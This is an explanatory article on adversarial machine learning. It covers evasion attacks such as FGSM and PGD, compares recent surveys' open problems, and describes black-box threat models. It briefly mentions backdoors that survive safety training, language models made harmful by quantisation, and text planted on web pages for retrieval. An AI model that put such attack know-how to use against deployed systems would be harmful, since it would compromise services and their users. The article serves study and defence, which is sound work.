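# Open problems in adversarial machine learning: what recent surveys say, and where black-box evasion fits

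## Adversarial examples and evasion attacks: the basic ideas

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It is best known for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. In the standard case, someone alters a photograph too faintly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the original correctly now labels it as something else. This is an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 references on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the work on evasion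 rests on a few ideas from image classification, most of which can be illustrated with a calculation done by hand.

### Loss, gradient and the attacker's problem

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a score for each class; the class with the highest score becomes the label. For an image, x is a list of pixel values. CIFAR-10, a public benchmark of colour images in ten classes, uses images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x holds 3,072 numbers. The scores also depend on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

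The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training uses the slopes with respect to θ to change the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps θ fixed and uses the slopes with respect to x to change the pixels so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both sets of slopes, so the attack takes little computation for anyone who has the model.

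Finding an adversarial example is then a constrained maximisation. With δ for the change to the input, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. A second constraint keeps every pixel inside its valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form and interpreted earlier attacks as attempts to solve it. High loss is a good proxy for what the attacker wants, which is a wrong label. With ten classes, a loss above about 2.3 guarantees an error, because the true class then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

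Another formulation is to find the smallest change to an input that flips its predicted label. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) consider this the wrong question for security work, and call the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed the main misconception about evasion. An attacker who can change the input further has no reason to stop just across the decision boundary, because a confident error is more useful. Finding the smallest change serves a separate purpose, which is to measure how sensitive a model is.

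Evasion is one of several families of attacks in the NIST taxonomy. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model itself before anyone uses the model. Backdoor attacks are a form of poisoning that plants a trigger pattern, so that the model errs when an input contains it. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters θ. The basic gradient attacks are white-box because the gradient with respect to x depends on θ. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and observe its outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two.

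### Norms and budgets

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and work on images mostly uses two. The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest absolute change to any single input value. A budget of ε in this norm lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits this total, so the attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

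The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means eight brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. Mądry and colleagues keep the original scale and write the same budget as 8. A change can be small in the ℓ∞ norm but large in the ℓ2 norm, or the reverse. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both norms, which is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget but smaller in ℓ2 than the change to the whole image.

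Budgets also depend on the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed 0.25 per pixel for MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, because nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink and people can still read the digits afterwards. In every case, ε is a rough proxy for whether a person would still give the same answer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this when they called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

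### How small changes add up

Why should a change of 3% per pixel matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a linear model. Take a classifier with two classes that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks the first class if the total is positive:

g(x) = w·x + b

Suppose that x has 3,072 inputs, that the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and that the score for some image is +0.9. The gradient of this score with respect to x is just the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 8/255 from every input whose weight is positive and adds 8/255 to every input whose weight is negative. Each input then pushes the score down by its absolute weight times 8/255, which on average is 0.0003. No single push is of any consequence, but all of them point the same way, and there are 3,072 of them:

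3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The score falls from +0.90 to about −0.06, and the label flips. (The sum assumes that no pixel already sits at the end of its range. In this example the margin for error is thin: if more than about one pixel in fifteen could not move, the label would hold.)

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, and all weights have the same absolute value of 0.01, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.017, about 55 times less than under the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images of an MNIST network gave little or no protection against adversarial examples. The network misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of them, depending on the kind of noise, compared with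 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n becomes, so a model with enough inputs is vulnerable to changes that nobody could see. This assumes that m stays fixed as n grows. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, for example, the shift still grows, but only as √n.

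### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not a linear model, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves roughly like one. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore applied the linear recipe to networks directly, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a single gradient computation. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss for the true label, and backpropagates to get the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Ignoring the sizes of the slopes, the attacker then adds ε to each value with a positive slope and subtracts ε from each value with a negative one.

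Under an ℓ∞ constraint, the attacker can discard the sizes of the gradient's components because each pixel has its own limit, and changing a pixel by less than that limit gains nothing. An ℓ2 constraint limits the combined change across all pixels, so the best linear step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists that version as the Fast Gradient L2 method.

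For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at a budget of 0.25. At the same budget, a maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, did little better, misclassifying 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the 2018 survey gives error rates of around 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Increasing the budget sixteenfold caused very few extra errors, which suggests that a single straight step makes poor use of a large budget.

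Researchers disagree about why FGSM works. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its central assumption. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions and bend where those regions meet, so the paper counted the regions along a line. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction does. The paper treats this as a refutation. The result does rule out strict linearity around the image, but a function can bend many times and still rise fairly steadily. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often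 linear enough for FGSM to get close to the result of a more careful search when the perturbation budget is small, but not when it is large.

### Projected gradient descent

That more careful search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces the single long step with several short ones and measures the slopes again before each one. The version that Mądry and colleagues used runs as follows.

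1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign, as in FGSM.
4. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one line of mathematics, in which Π stands for the projection:

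xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Projected gradient descent is called "descent" even though the attack increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection scales the whole change down to length ε if its length exceeds ε.

Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8. A colour value that starts at 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start moves it to 117. If its slope stays positive, it climbs through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so it is held at the limit of 128 and stays there. If the slope changes sign halfway because the other pixels have changed, the value moves back down, a correction that single-step FGSM cannot make.

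Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, depends on how strong the attack is. Mądry and colleagues measured it on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With the same budget for each attack, it classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. They also cited an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so the 70% figure is evidence only that the attack was weak.

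To see whether a better search could do much more damage, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at many different places but with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. They conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist where PGD does not find them. A failed search therefore does not prove that a model is robust, even though a single successful adversarial example is enough to prove a weakness.

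### From spam filters to deep networks

Evasion attacks were studied long before they became well known. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. The attacks started with the words that had the largest absolute weights, misspelling "bad" words and adding "good" ones. This is the same method as in the earlier linear example, with words in place of pixels. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

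Many people expected nonlinear models to resist evasion better than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on just 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli later attributed it to the attack, which had been designed for linear classifiers. Biggio and Roli also co-wrote the paper that overturned the result, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 although its online copy carries the later year. Its attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill and projects the altered file back whenever it strays beyond a maximum distance from the original. This evaded both nonlinear classifiers and neural networks. The method is close to PGD, which came four years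 later, but lacks PGD's random start and use of gradient signs.

Szegedy and colleagues independently found adversarial examples in deep image networks, in a paper that circulated at the end of 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to see what networks learn, not to attack them, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were nearly invisible. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples", and research on the subject grew so quickly that many authors began to date the whole field from 2014.

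In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an IEEE Access survey that shares its main title with the NIST taxonomy, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call the 2014 date a widespread misconception. Biggio and Roli had said the same more than eight years earlier. Researchers who took 2014 as the starting point had to rediscover some earlier findings. For example, adversaries defeated defensive distillation, an early defence for deep networks, by preparing attacks on their own substitute model. Biggio and colleagues had already described this approach in 2013.

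## What the recent surveys cover and which open problems they name

Several large surveys of adversarial machine learning have appeared since early 2025. Four of them cover either the whole field or all of one side of it: the NIST taxonomy, the IEEE Access survey by Tekeste and colleagues, and a pair by Baoyuan Wu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and his co-authors, one on attacks and one on defences. The four differ in what material they include and how they divide the field, which explains much, but not all, of their disagreement about open problems.

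### Scope, selection and taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. They drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, but give no search terms or criteria for choosing papers. They aimed to standardise terminology and cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, and they do not claim to be exhaustive. They leave out conventional cyberattacks on the platforms that host AI systems and take no position on how much risk an organisation should accept. The March 2025 edition is the latest on NIST's page, which also has a corrected file from April 2025 and a note from that June about an error on the page where the index of attacks begins. NIST has left that error for a future revision.

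The taxonomy first separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces content. It then sorts attacks on predictive systems by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt the service (availability), make the model give wrong outputs (integrity) or extract information (privacy). The six capabilities include control over training data, control over test inputs, and query access, which lets the attacker submit inputs and receive predictions. This edition adds an index that gives most classes of attack an identifier. In slides about the update, Vassilev says that the index lets people refer to attacks precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance.

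Tekeste and colleagues describe their selection in more detail. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, SpringerLink and Google Scholar for work published since 2002, and ran the last search in March 2026. Each query paired a subject term, such as "evasion attack" or "model extraction", with one such as "defense", "benchmark" or "survey". They started with 437 candidate sources, removed 25 duplicates and screened the remaining 412 for relevance. The final bibliography has 253 entries. They cover attacks and then defences at each of four stages: data collection and preparation, training, testing and evaluation, and deployment and monitoring. They also include case studies on vehicles, medicine, finance, language systems and connected devices, and match the research to standards and laws such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act.

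The other two surveys also follow the life of a model, but divide it more finely, into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* that May, sorts attacks into backdoor attacks, weight attacks and adversarial examples. Backdoor attacks can occur at pre-training, training and inference. Weight attacks, which alter the parameters of a finished model directly, can occur at post-training, deployment and inference. Adversarial examples occur only at inference. The survey also covers generative models and beneficial uses of these techniques. Its companion, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* that September. An earlier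 survey with the same title, by largely the same team (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), used the same three kinds of attack and the same five stages.

These schemes define "deployment" differently. Vassilev and colleagues use it for everything after training, so they count evasion as a deployment-time attack. In the five-stage scheme, evasion happens at inference and deployment is a separate step. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a paper on rating the severity of attacks on language models, distinguishes deployment attacks, which target a model installed on a device such as a server or phone, from inference attacks, which send test samples to the model. Tekeste and colleagues split evasion between testing and deployment.

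Surveys that deal only with language models use more stages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) has eight, including one for retrieved documents and memory and another for tool use. It also treats black-box access as something that can change during an attack. An attacker may start as an ordinary black-box user, plant text on a public web page, wait for a system to retrieve it, and use the system's behaviour to gain further access. In work on image classifiers, the attacker's access usually stays fixed throughout.

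### The open problems compared

Vassilev and colleagues name three key challenges. Robustness trades off against accuracy and other desirable properties, and in most cases there is no mathematically optimal balance. There are few theoretical guarantees, and some results imply that fully robust systems may be impossible without additional assumptions. Evaluation is unreliable because researchers test defences using different assumptions and methods.

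They next discuss scale. No single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. Many datasets contain only labels and links to samples on other people's servers, which the developer cannot secure. Open-source tools for poisoning images make this worse, because attackers can use them for a large-scale attack even though they were made to help artists protect their copyright.

A related supply-chain problem arises when an organisation deploys a model that someone else trained. Poisoned behaviour can survive safety training and appear only when triggered, and the organisation may be unable to audit the model's weights as programmers audit open-source code. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work by Goldwasser and co-authors on provably undetectable hidden behaviours, but leave open whether such an attack can be made practical.

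According to Vassilev and colleagues, combining inputs such as images and text does not seem to make a model robust to attack if it is trained only on clean data. Attacks on one modality can still compromise the model, as when an attacker alters a picture but leaves its caption intact, and researchers have found efficient ways to attack several modalities at once. Adversarial training may also require too much computation as the number of combinations of modalities grows.

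Quantised models store their weights at low precision, typically in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, so they can run on phones and other small devices. They inherit the original model's weaknesses, and the loss of precision adds more. According to one recent result, an attacker can prepare a language model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when someone quantises it, so tests of the original would miss the problem.

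Tekeste and colleagues group their research priorities by time frame. For the next one or two years, they want shared benchmarks and threat models, ways to adapt adversarial training to very large models with a reasonable amount of computation, and tests in realistic physical conditions. They also want researchers to check whether assumptions drawn more than a decade ago from small, closed test sets still hold for current models. For years three to five, they list certified defences that scale, multimodal robustness, the weaknesses of AI agents that reason over many steps, and automated tools that search for vulnerabilities. Beyond five years, they hope for a theory of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and for systems that repair themselves.

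In their abstract, they also single out certified robustness for language as a gap. An attacker on a text classifier swaps synonyms, inserts words or paraphrases, and these edits are hard to capture with the norms that work for pixels. Robustness proofs exist for word substitutions, but they scale much worse than those for images. The list of priorities includes certified defences in general, but not for text specifically.

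In the abstract of their attacks survey, Wu and colleagues mainly conclude that defences protecting a single stage are insufficient against coordinated attacks on several stages. They call for monitoring across the life cycle, adaptive hardening and unified threat models. A dash in the last column of the table means only that this abstract does not raise the problem.

| Open problem | Vassilev and colleagues | Tekeste and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, attacks survey (abstract) |
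|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness versus accuracy and other properties | Key challenge | Medium term: treat them jointly. Long term: a theory of the trade-off | – |
| Guarantees and their limits | Key challenge | Medium term: certified defences that scale | – |
| Evaluation | Key challenge | Short term: shared benchmarks and threat models | Unified threat models |
| Scale | Further topic: training data that nobody fully controls | Short term: the cost of adversarial training for large models | – |
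| Supply chain | Further topic | Among the attacks, not the priorities | – |
| Multimodal models | Further topic | Medium term | – |
| Quantised models | Further topic | In passing: backdoors can survive quantisation | – |
| AI agents | Outside the list: research at an early stage | Medium term, with a separate discussion | – |
| Physical and sensor conditions | Among the attacks, not the challenges | Short term | – |
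| Whether older assumptions hold for large models | – | Short term | – |
| Attacks across several stages | – | Outside the list: a need for end-to-end robustness | Main conclusion |
| Black-box evasion | Outside the list: the attacker's need to save queries | – | – |

All three columns have an entry for evaluation, and the two full lists also share the trade-offs, multimodal models and the search for guarantees. However, the same heading can cover different problems. Under "scale", Vassilev and colleagues are concerned with where training data comes from, while Tekeste and colleagues are concerned with the cost of training a robust model, and solving either problem would not help with the other.

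Scope and timing explain most of the remaining gaps. NIST's readers buy and deploy models that others have built, so supply chains and quantisation matter to them. Timing is probably the better explanation for the gap on agents. Vassilev and colleagues gave agents two paragraphs in March 2025 and called security research on them early-stage. A year later, Tekeste and colleagues could describe four categories of threat, from malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text to harmful messages that spread between agents.

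The conclusion that Wu and colleagues reach also partly reflects the design of their survey. They sort attacks by stage and find attacks at every stage, which leads easily to a call for defences that span them all. The advice may well be right, but a taxonomy is not enough to establish that single-stage defences fail against coordinated attacks. That requires testing those defences against such attacks.

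The surveys also differ in how they respond to these problems, and their scope does not explain this difference. Vassilev and colleagues take the theoretical limits as a reason for organisations to look beyond adversarial testing and manage a risk that may never go away. Tekeste and colleagues want the field to replace its cycle of attack and defence with "a single theory of resilience". If the impossibility results hold for the systems people use, such a theory would have to describe how much robustness is attainable and with what trade-offs, rather than how to end successful attacks.

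### Where black-box evasion sits

Black-box evasion is on neither of the two full lists, although both surveys treat it as a distinct kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an integrity violation (NISTAML.025). Their index lists it beside ordinary evasion (NISTAML.022), while the main text discusses it as a form of evasion. Its defining capability is query access, which an attacker also needs for most privacy attacks and for attacks that waste a model's time and energy. A service that lets strangers submit inputs and read the predictions is therefore exposed to all of these attacks.

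Transfer attacks fit this definition badly, because an attacker who builds an adversarial example on a surrogate model may send the target nothing until the final attempt. Vassilev and colleagues give transfer a separate heading and no identifier. They name two main classes of black-box evasion, score-based attacks, which use the target's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only its labels. A few pages earlier, however, they count transfer among the methods for black-box settings. Tekeste and colleagues also include transfer in their account of black-box evasion, but when they coded papers by threat model, they recorded white-box, black-box and transfer as separate values. Figures for "black-box attacks" from two surveys may therefore not be comparable, because one may include transfer and the other may not.

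Tekeste and colleagues place white-box evasion at the testing stage and black-box evasion at deployment. They reason that developers test a model with full access, while outsiders attack the finished product through an interface that limits the number of queries and may return only labels. This fits a commercial service whose owner keeps the weights secret, but not a model with public weights, since anyone can run a white-box attack on it after release. Developers can also run black-box attacks during testing. The stage of an attack is therefore separate from the attacker's knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues treat the two separately for predictive AI. The generative half of their taxonomy has sections on stages, goals and capabilities but none on the attacker's knowledge, so black-box evasion has no direct counterpart there.

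Wu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by placing all adversarial examples at the inference stage, regardless of what the attacker knows. Black-box attacks evidently matter to the group, since their project page for both surveys links to BlackboxBench, a benchmark for these attacks.

Black-box evasion is most likely missing from the lists because the authors wrote them from the defender's side. A model that withstood every white-box attack within a given budget would also withstand every black-box attack within it, since the black-box attacker can make the same changes but has less information for choosing among them. Black-box evasion is therefore not a separate problem for someone trying to build such a model. Vassilev and colleagues do identify a "primary challenge" in black-box evasion, but it is the attacker's challenge of using fewer queries.

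That framing works only if robust models are achievable. Until they are, it matters how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker cannot see inside the model. Tekeste and colleagues report one comparison from bank fraud detection, in which attackers with full knowledge evaded some of the detectors almost every time, while those under more realistic black-box conditions succeeded in 60 to 75% of cases. The data was proprietary and came from a single institution, so these figures are hard to check and may not hold elsewhere. They suggest that secrecy reduced the attackers' success but did not come close to stopping them. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, so the lack of a corresponding entry on the defender's list is a real gap.

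### How much weight the surveys can bear

Surveys reflect the interests of the field they describe. Tekeste and colleagues acknowledge that image classification and language processing largely shaped their taxonomy, because most of the research is in those areas. Both surveys by Wu and his co-authors appeared in journals with a strong focus on computer vision. This doesn't make the surveys wrong about images, but the number of papers on a weakness is a poor guide to how often anyone exploits it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which people trying to get past a commercial phishing detector cropped, masked or blurred their images and used none of the optimisation methods common in the literature.

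The screening behind the IEEE Access survey was less rigorous than it looks. NIST counted over 11,000 references on one preprint server in about three and a half years. Tekeste and colleagues searched four databases with broad terms for work from more than two decades, but started from 437 sources. NIST counted preprints and they were mainly after peer-reviewed work, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size, so much of the selection must have happened before the first number they report. They say they combined manual curation with a protocol, but the protocol cannot make the manual part repeatable, and they do not break down why sources dropped out after the first 412.

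Their criteria also favor older work. One criterion is "highly cited articles published in reputable venues", and citations take years to accumulate. It is unclear whether every paper had to meet this criterion or whether it was one of several ways to qualify. The abstract refers to "over 250 peer-reviewed contributions", but the 253 references include six ISO/IEC standards and a practical guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, so at most 246 are peer-reviewed.

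When several surveys make the same claim, they are often repeating one source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Tekeste and colleagues write that for 20 years adaptive attacks have defeated each new defence within months. Their only reference for this is a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which cannot be evidence for the years since. They rely on this paper even though they ask the field to retest its legacy results. Vassilev and colleagues cite the same paper when they describe how defences fail, but they add two other studies that broke ten detection methods and 13 defences. The surveys also cite each other. For example, the IEEE Access survey cites the NIST taxonomy.

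Summarising hundreds of papers also introduces errors. Tekeste and colleagues credit the division between predictive and generative AI to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it comes from the taxonomy, which is a separate document. They cite a paper on feature denoising, a defence against evasion, as evidence about the persistence of backdoors. They also write that ZOO, an early black-box attack, built on the idea of attacking a surrogate model. But ZOO estimates gradients from the target's own confidence scores, and the original paper's title ends with "without Training Substitute Models". The journal accepted the survey 19 days after receiving it, which left reviewers little time to check its 253 references.

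The NIST taxonomy is more careful, but it condenses its sources heavily. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, citing a single reference. They do not say which images the attackers altered, how large a change they allowed, or how often the attack failed within 1,000 queries. Without those details, a system's owner cannot use the figure to decide how many queries are safe to permit.

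## What the attacker is assumed to know, see and control

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources, including details that a figure such as 1,000 queries leaves out when given alone. Researchers use "black-box" for attackers who differ in all four respects.

### The parts of a threat model

An evasion attacker's goal is a wrong output, but papers differ on which wrong outputs count. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, which on CIFAR-10 means any of nine out of ten, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label. If a detector's only labels are "malicious" and "harmless", the two goals are the same, because each input has only one wrong label.

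Knowledge is what the attacker can see, and capability is what they can change or do. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI. Attackers may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time, or the source code of the learning algorithm, and they may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, since it describes attackers who can alter training samples but not their labels. Querying involves both capability and knowledge, because the attacker acts by sending a query and learns from the reply.

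Attackers face limits beyond the perturbation budget. All of them have limited time and money, and those who query the target may also have a limited number of queries.

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model, its training data and its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). They concede that this is a very strong assumption. Its main purpose is to test systems and their defences against the worst case. The definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A defence that withstands such an attacker does not rely on secrecy, so it still works if the model's weights leak.

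Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they require no knowledge of the system and go through the same interface ordinary customers use. "Practical" describes what an attack requires, not how often attackers try it or succeed.

Grey-box attackers may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. In security and finance, they may know which features the system computes from raw data as input to the model. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) suggests that most real attackers are grey-box. This is plausible, but the category is too broad to reveal much about what a particular attacker knows.

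Researchers disagree on how to distinguish black-box from grey-box attacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes all query attacks as grey-box, because each reply reveals something about the target, and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks. Under that scheme, both of NIST's main classes of black-box evasion would count as grey-box.

### How many settings "black-box" covers

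Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, replace the single label with a finer scheme. ("SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) They collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023 and sorted them by four assumptions:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt
- what the target returns: only a label, scores for the few most likely classes ("top-k"), or scores for every class
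- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data
- whether the attacker has enough of that data to train a useful model

Each assumption matches some real situation. Someone who writes malware for a victim's computer may be unable to test it against the victim's detector. Another attacker may have the model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where they can query it without limit but cannot read its parameters. Many commercial services return only the top-k scores, because customers have little use for tens of thousands of scores.

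Pre-trained models complicate the scheme because an attacker who downloads one benefits from the data its makers used, even with no data of their own. Suya and colleagues therefore classify this attacker by how closely the makers' data resembles the target's.

The table shows where they found attacks. A dash means that they found none.

| Attacker's data, compared with the target's | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
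|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little to train on (or none) | Several | Many | One | Many |
| No overlap, enough to train on | – | – | – | – |
| Partial overlap, too little | Several | – | – | One |
| Partial overlap, enough | – | – | – | – |
| Same distribution, too little | Many | Several | – | Many |
| Same distribution, enough | Many | Two | – | Several |

Half of the 24 combinations are empty, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that differs from the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can gather loosely similar images from the internet but few can sample from a company's private training data. The top-k column contains only one attack.

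Systems that fall in an empty cell may still be vulnerable, because attackers can always ignore information. An attack that needs only labels also works on a target that returns scores. Nobody knows how much the extra information would help the attacker.

Suya and colleagues tested this for top-k scores by adapting Square Attack, a score-based random search, to a target that returns only its top label and that label's score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the adapted version clearly beat the one existing top-k attack, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better still. An attacker can always ignore the extra score, so this result suggests that the methods for using it are immature. When methods are mature, fuller feedback can make a large difference. At 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack at 20% success, compared with nearly 100%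 for attacks that see every score.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

A new attack often looks better than an old one because it assumes a better-informed attacker. Suya and colleagues tested one reported improvement, that of ODS-RGF over Square Attack. ODS-RGF is a query attack that uses surrogate models to choose promising search directions. Its original paper reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. The improvement could have come from the method or just from having the surrogates.

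To separate the two, Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest way. They built an adversarial example on the surrogates, tried it on the target, and ran Square Attack only when it failed.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | Yes | 100% | 117 |

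Given equal information, the older attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one that had supposedly surpassed it. The average of 117 also combines easy and hard images. An image takes about one query when the first attempt transfers. If the remaining images need about as many queries as Square Attack's usual average, they can make up only about 5% of all images. A limit of 100 queries per image would therefore stop very few of these attacks.

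Suya and colleagues write that claims of improvement can often fail in this way, but their experiment, which they call preliminary, overturns only one claim. It shows how easily a reversal can happen but doesn't measure how common reversals are.

Some later papers state their assumptions more fully. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies an attacker with complete access to one or more surrogates, no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and no queries to the target while building the attack. These assumptions determine the attacker's column in the table but not the row, which depends on how the surrogate's training data relates to the target's. The row matters because hidden knowledge of the target's data and number of classes inflates transfer scores, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025).

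Attackers could also use queries to copy the target and then attack the copy. They would have to make the copy only once, but doing so would take many queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needs at least four million for models trained on CIFAR-10.

Computing time is another hidden assumption. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of iterations, typically 10 for untargeted attacks, although a real attacker would care how long each iteration takes. Suya and colleagues instead gave 11 transfer attacks 30 minutes per batch of images. Two of these, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM, are variants of the fast gradient sign method. SMI-FGSM did slightly better after equal numbers of iterations, but MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast and did better in equal time. With enough iterations, its success rate in targeted attacks on one network rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

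An attacker without queries would struggle to know when to stop iterating. In these experiments, the adversarial examples fooled the surrogates almost at once, well before success on the target levelled off. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations even though the loss on the surrogate kept rising. Researchers can find the peak by testing the target after every iteration, but the attacker they are modelling can't, so the peak figures overstate what that attacker could expect to achieve.

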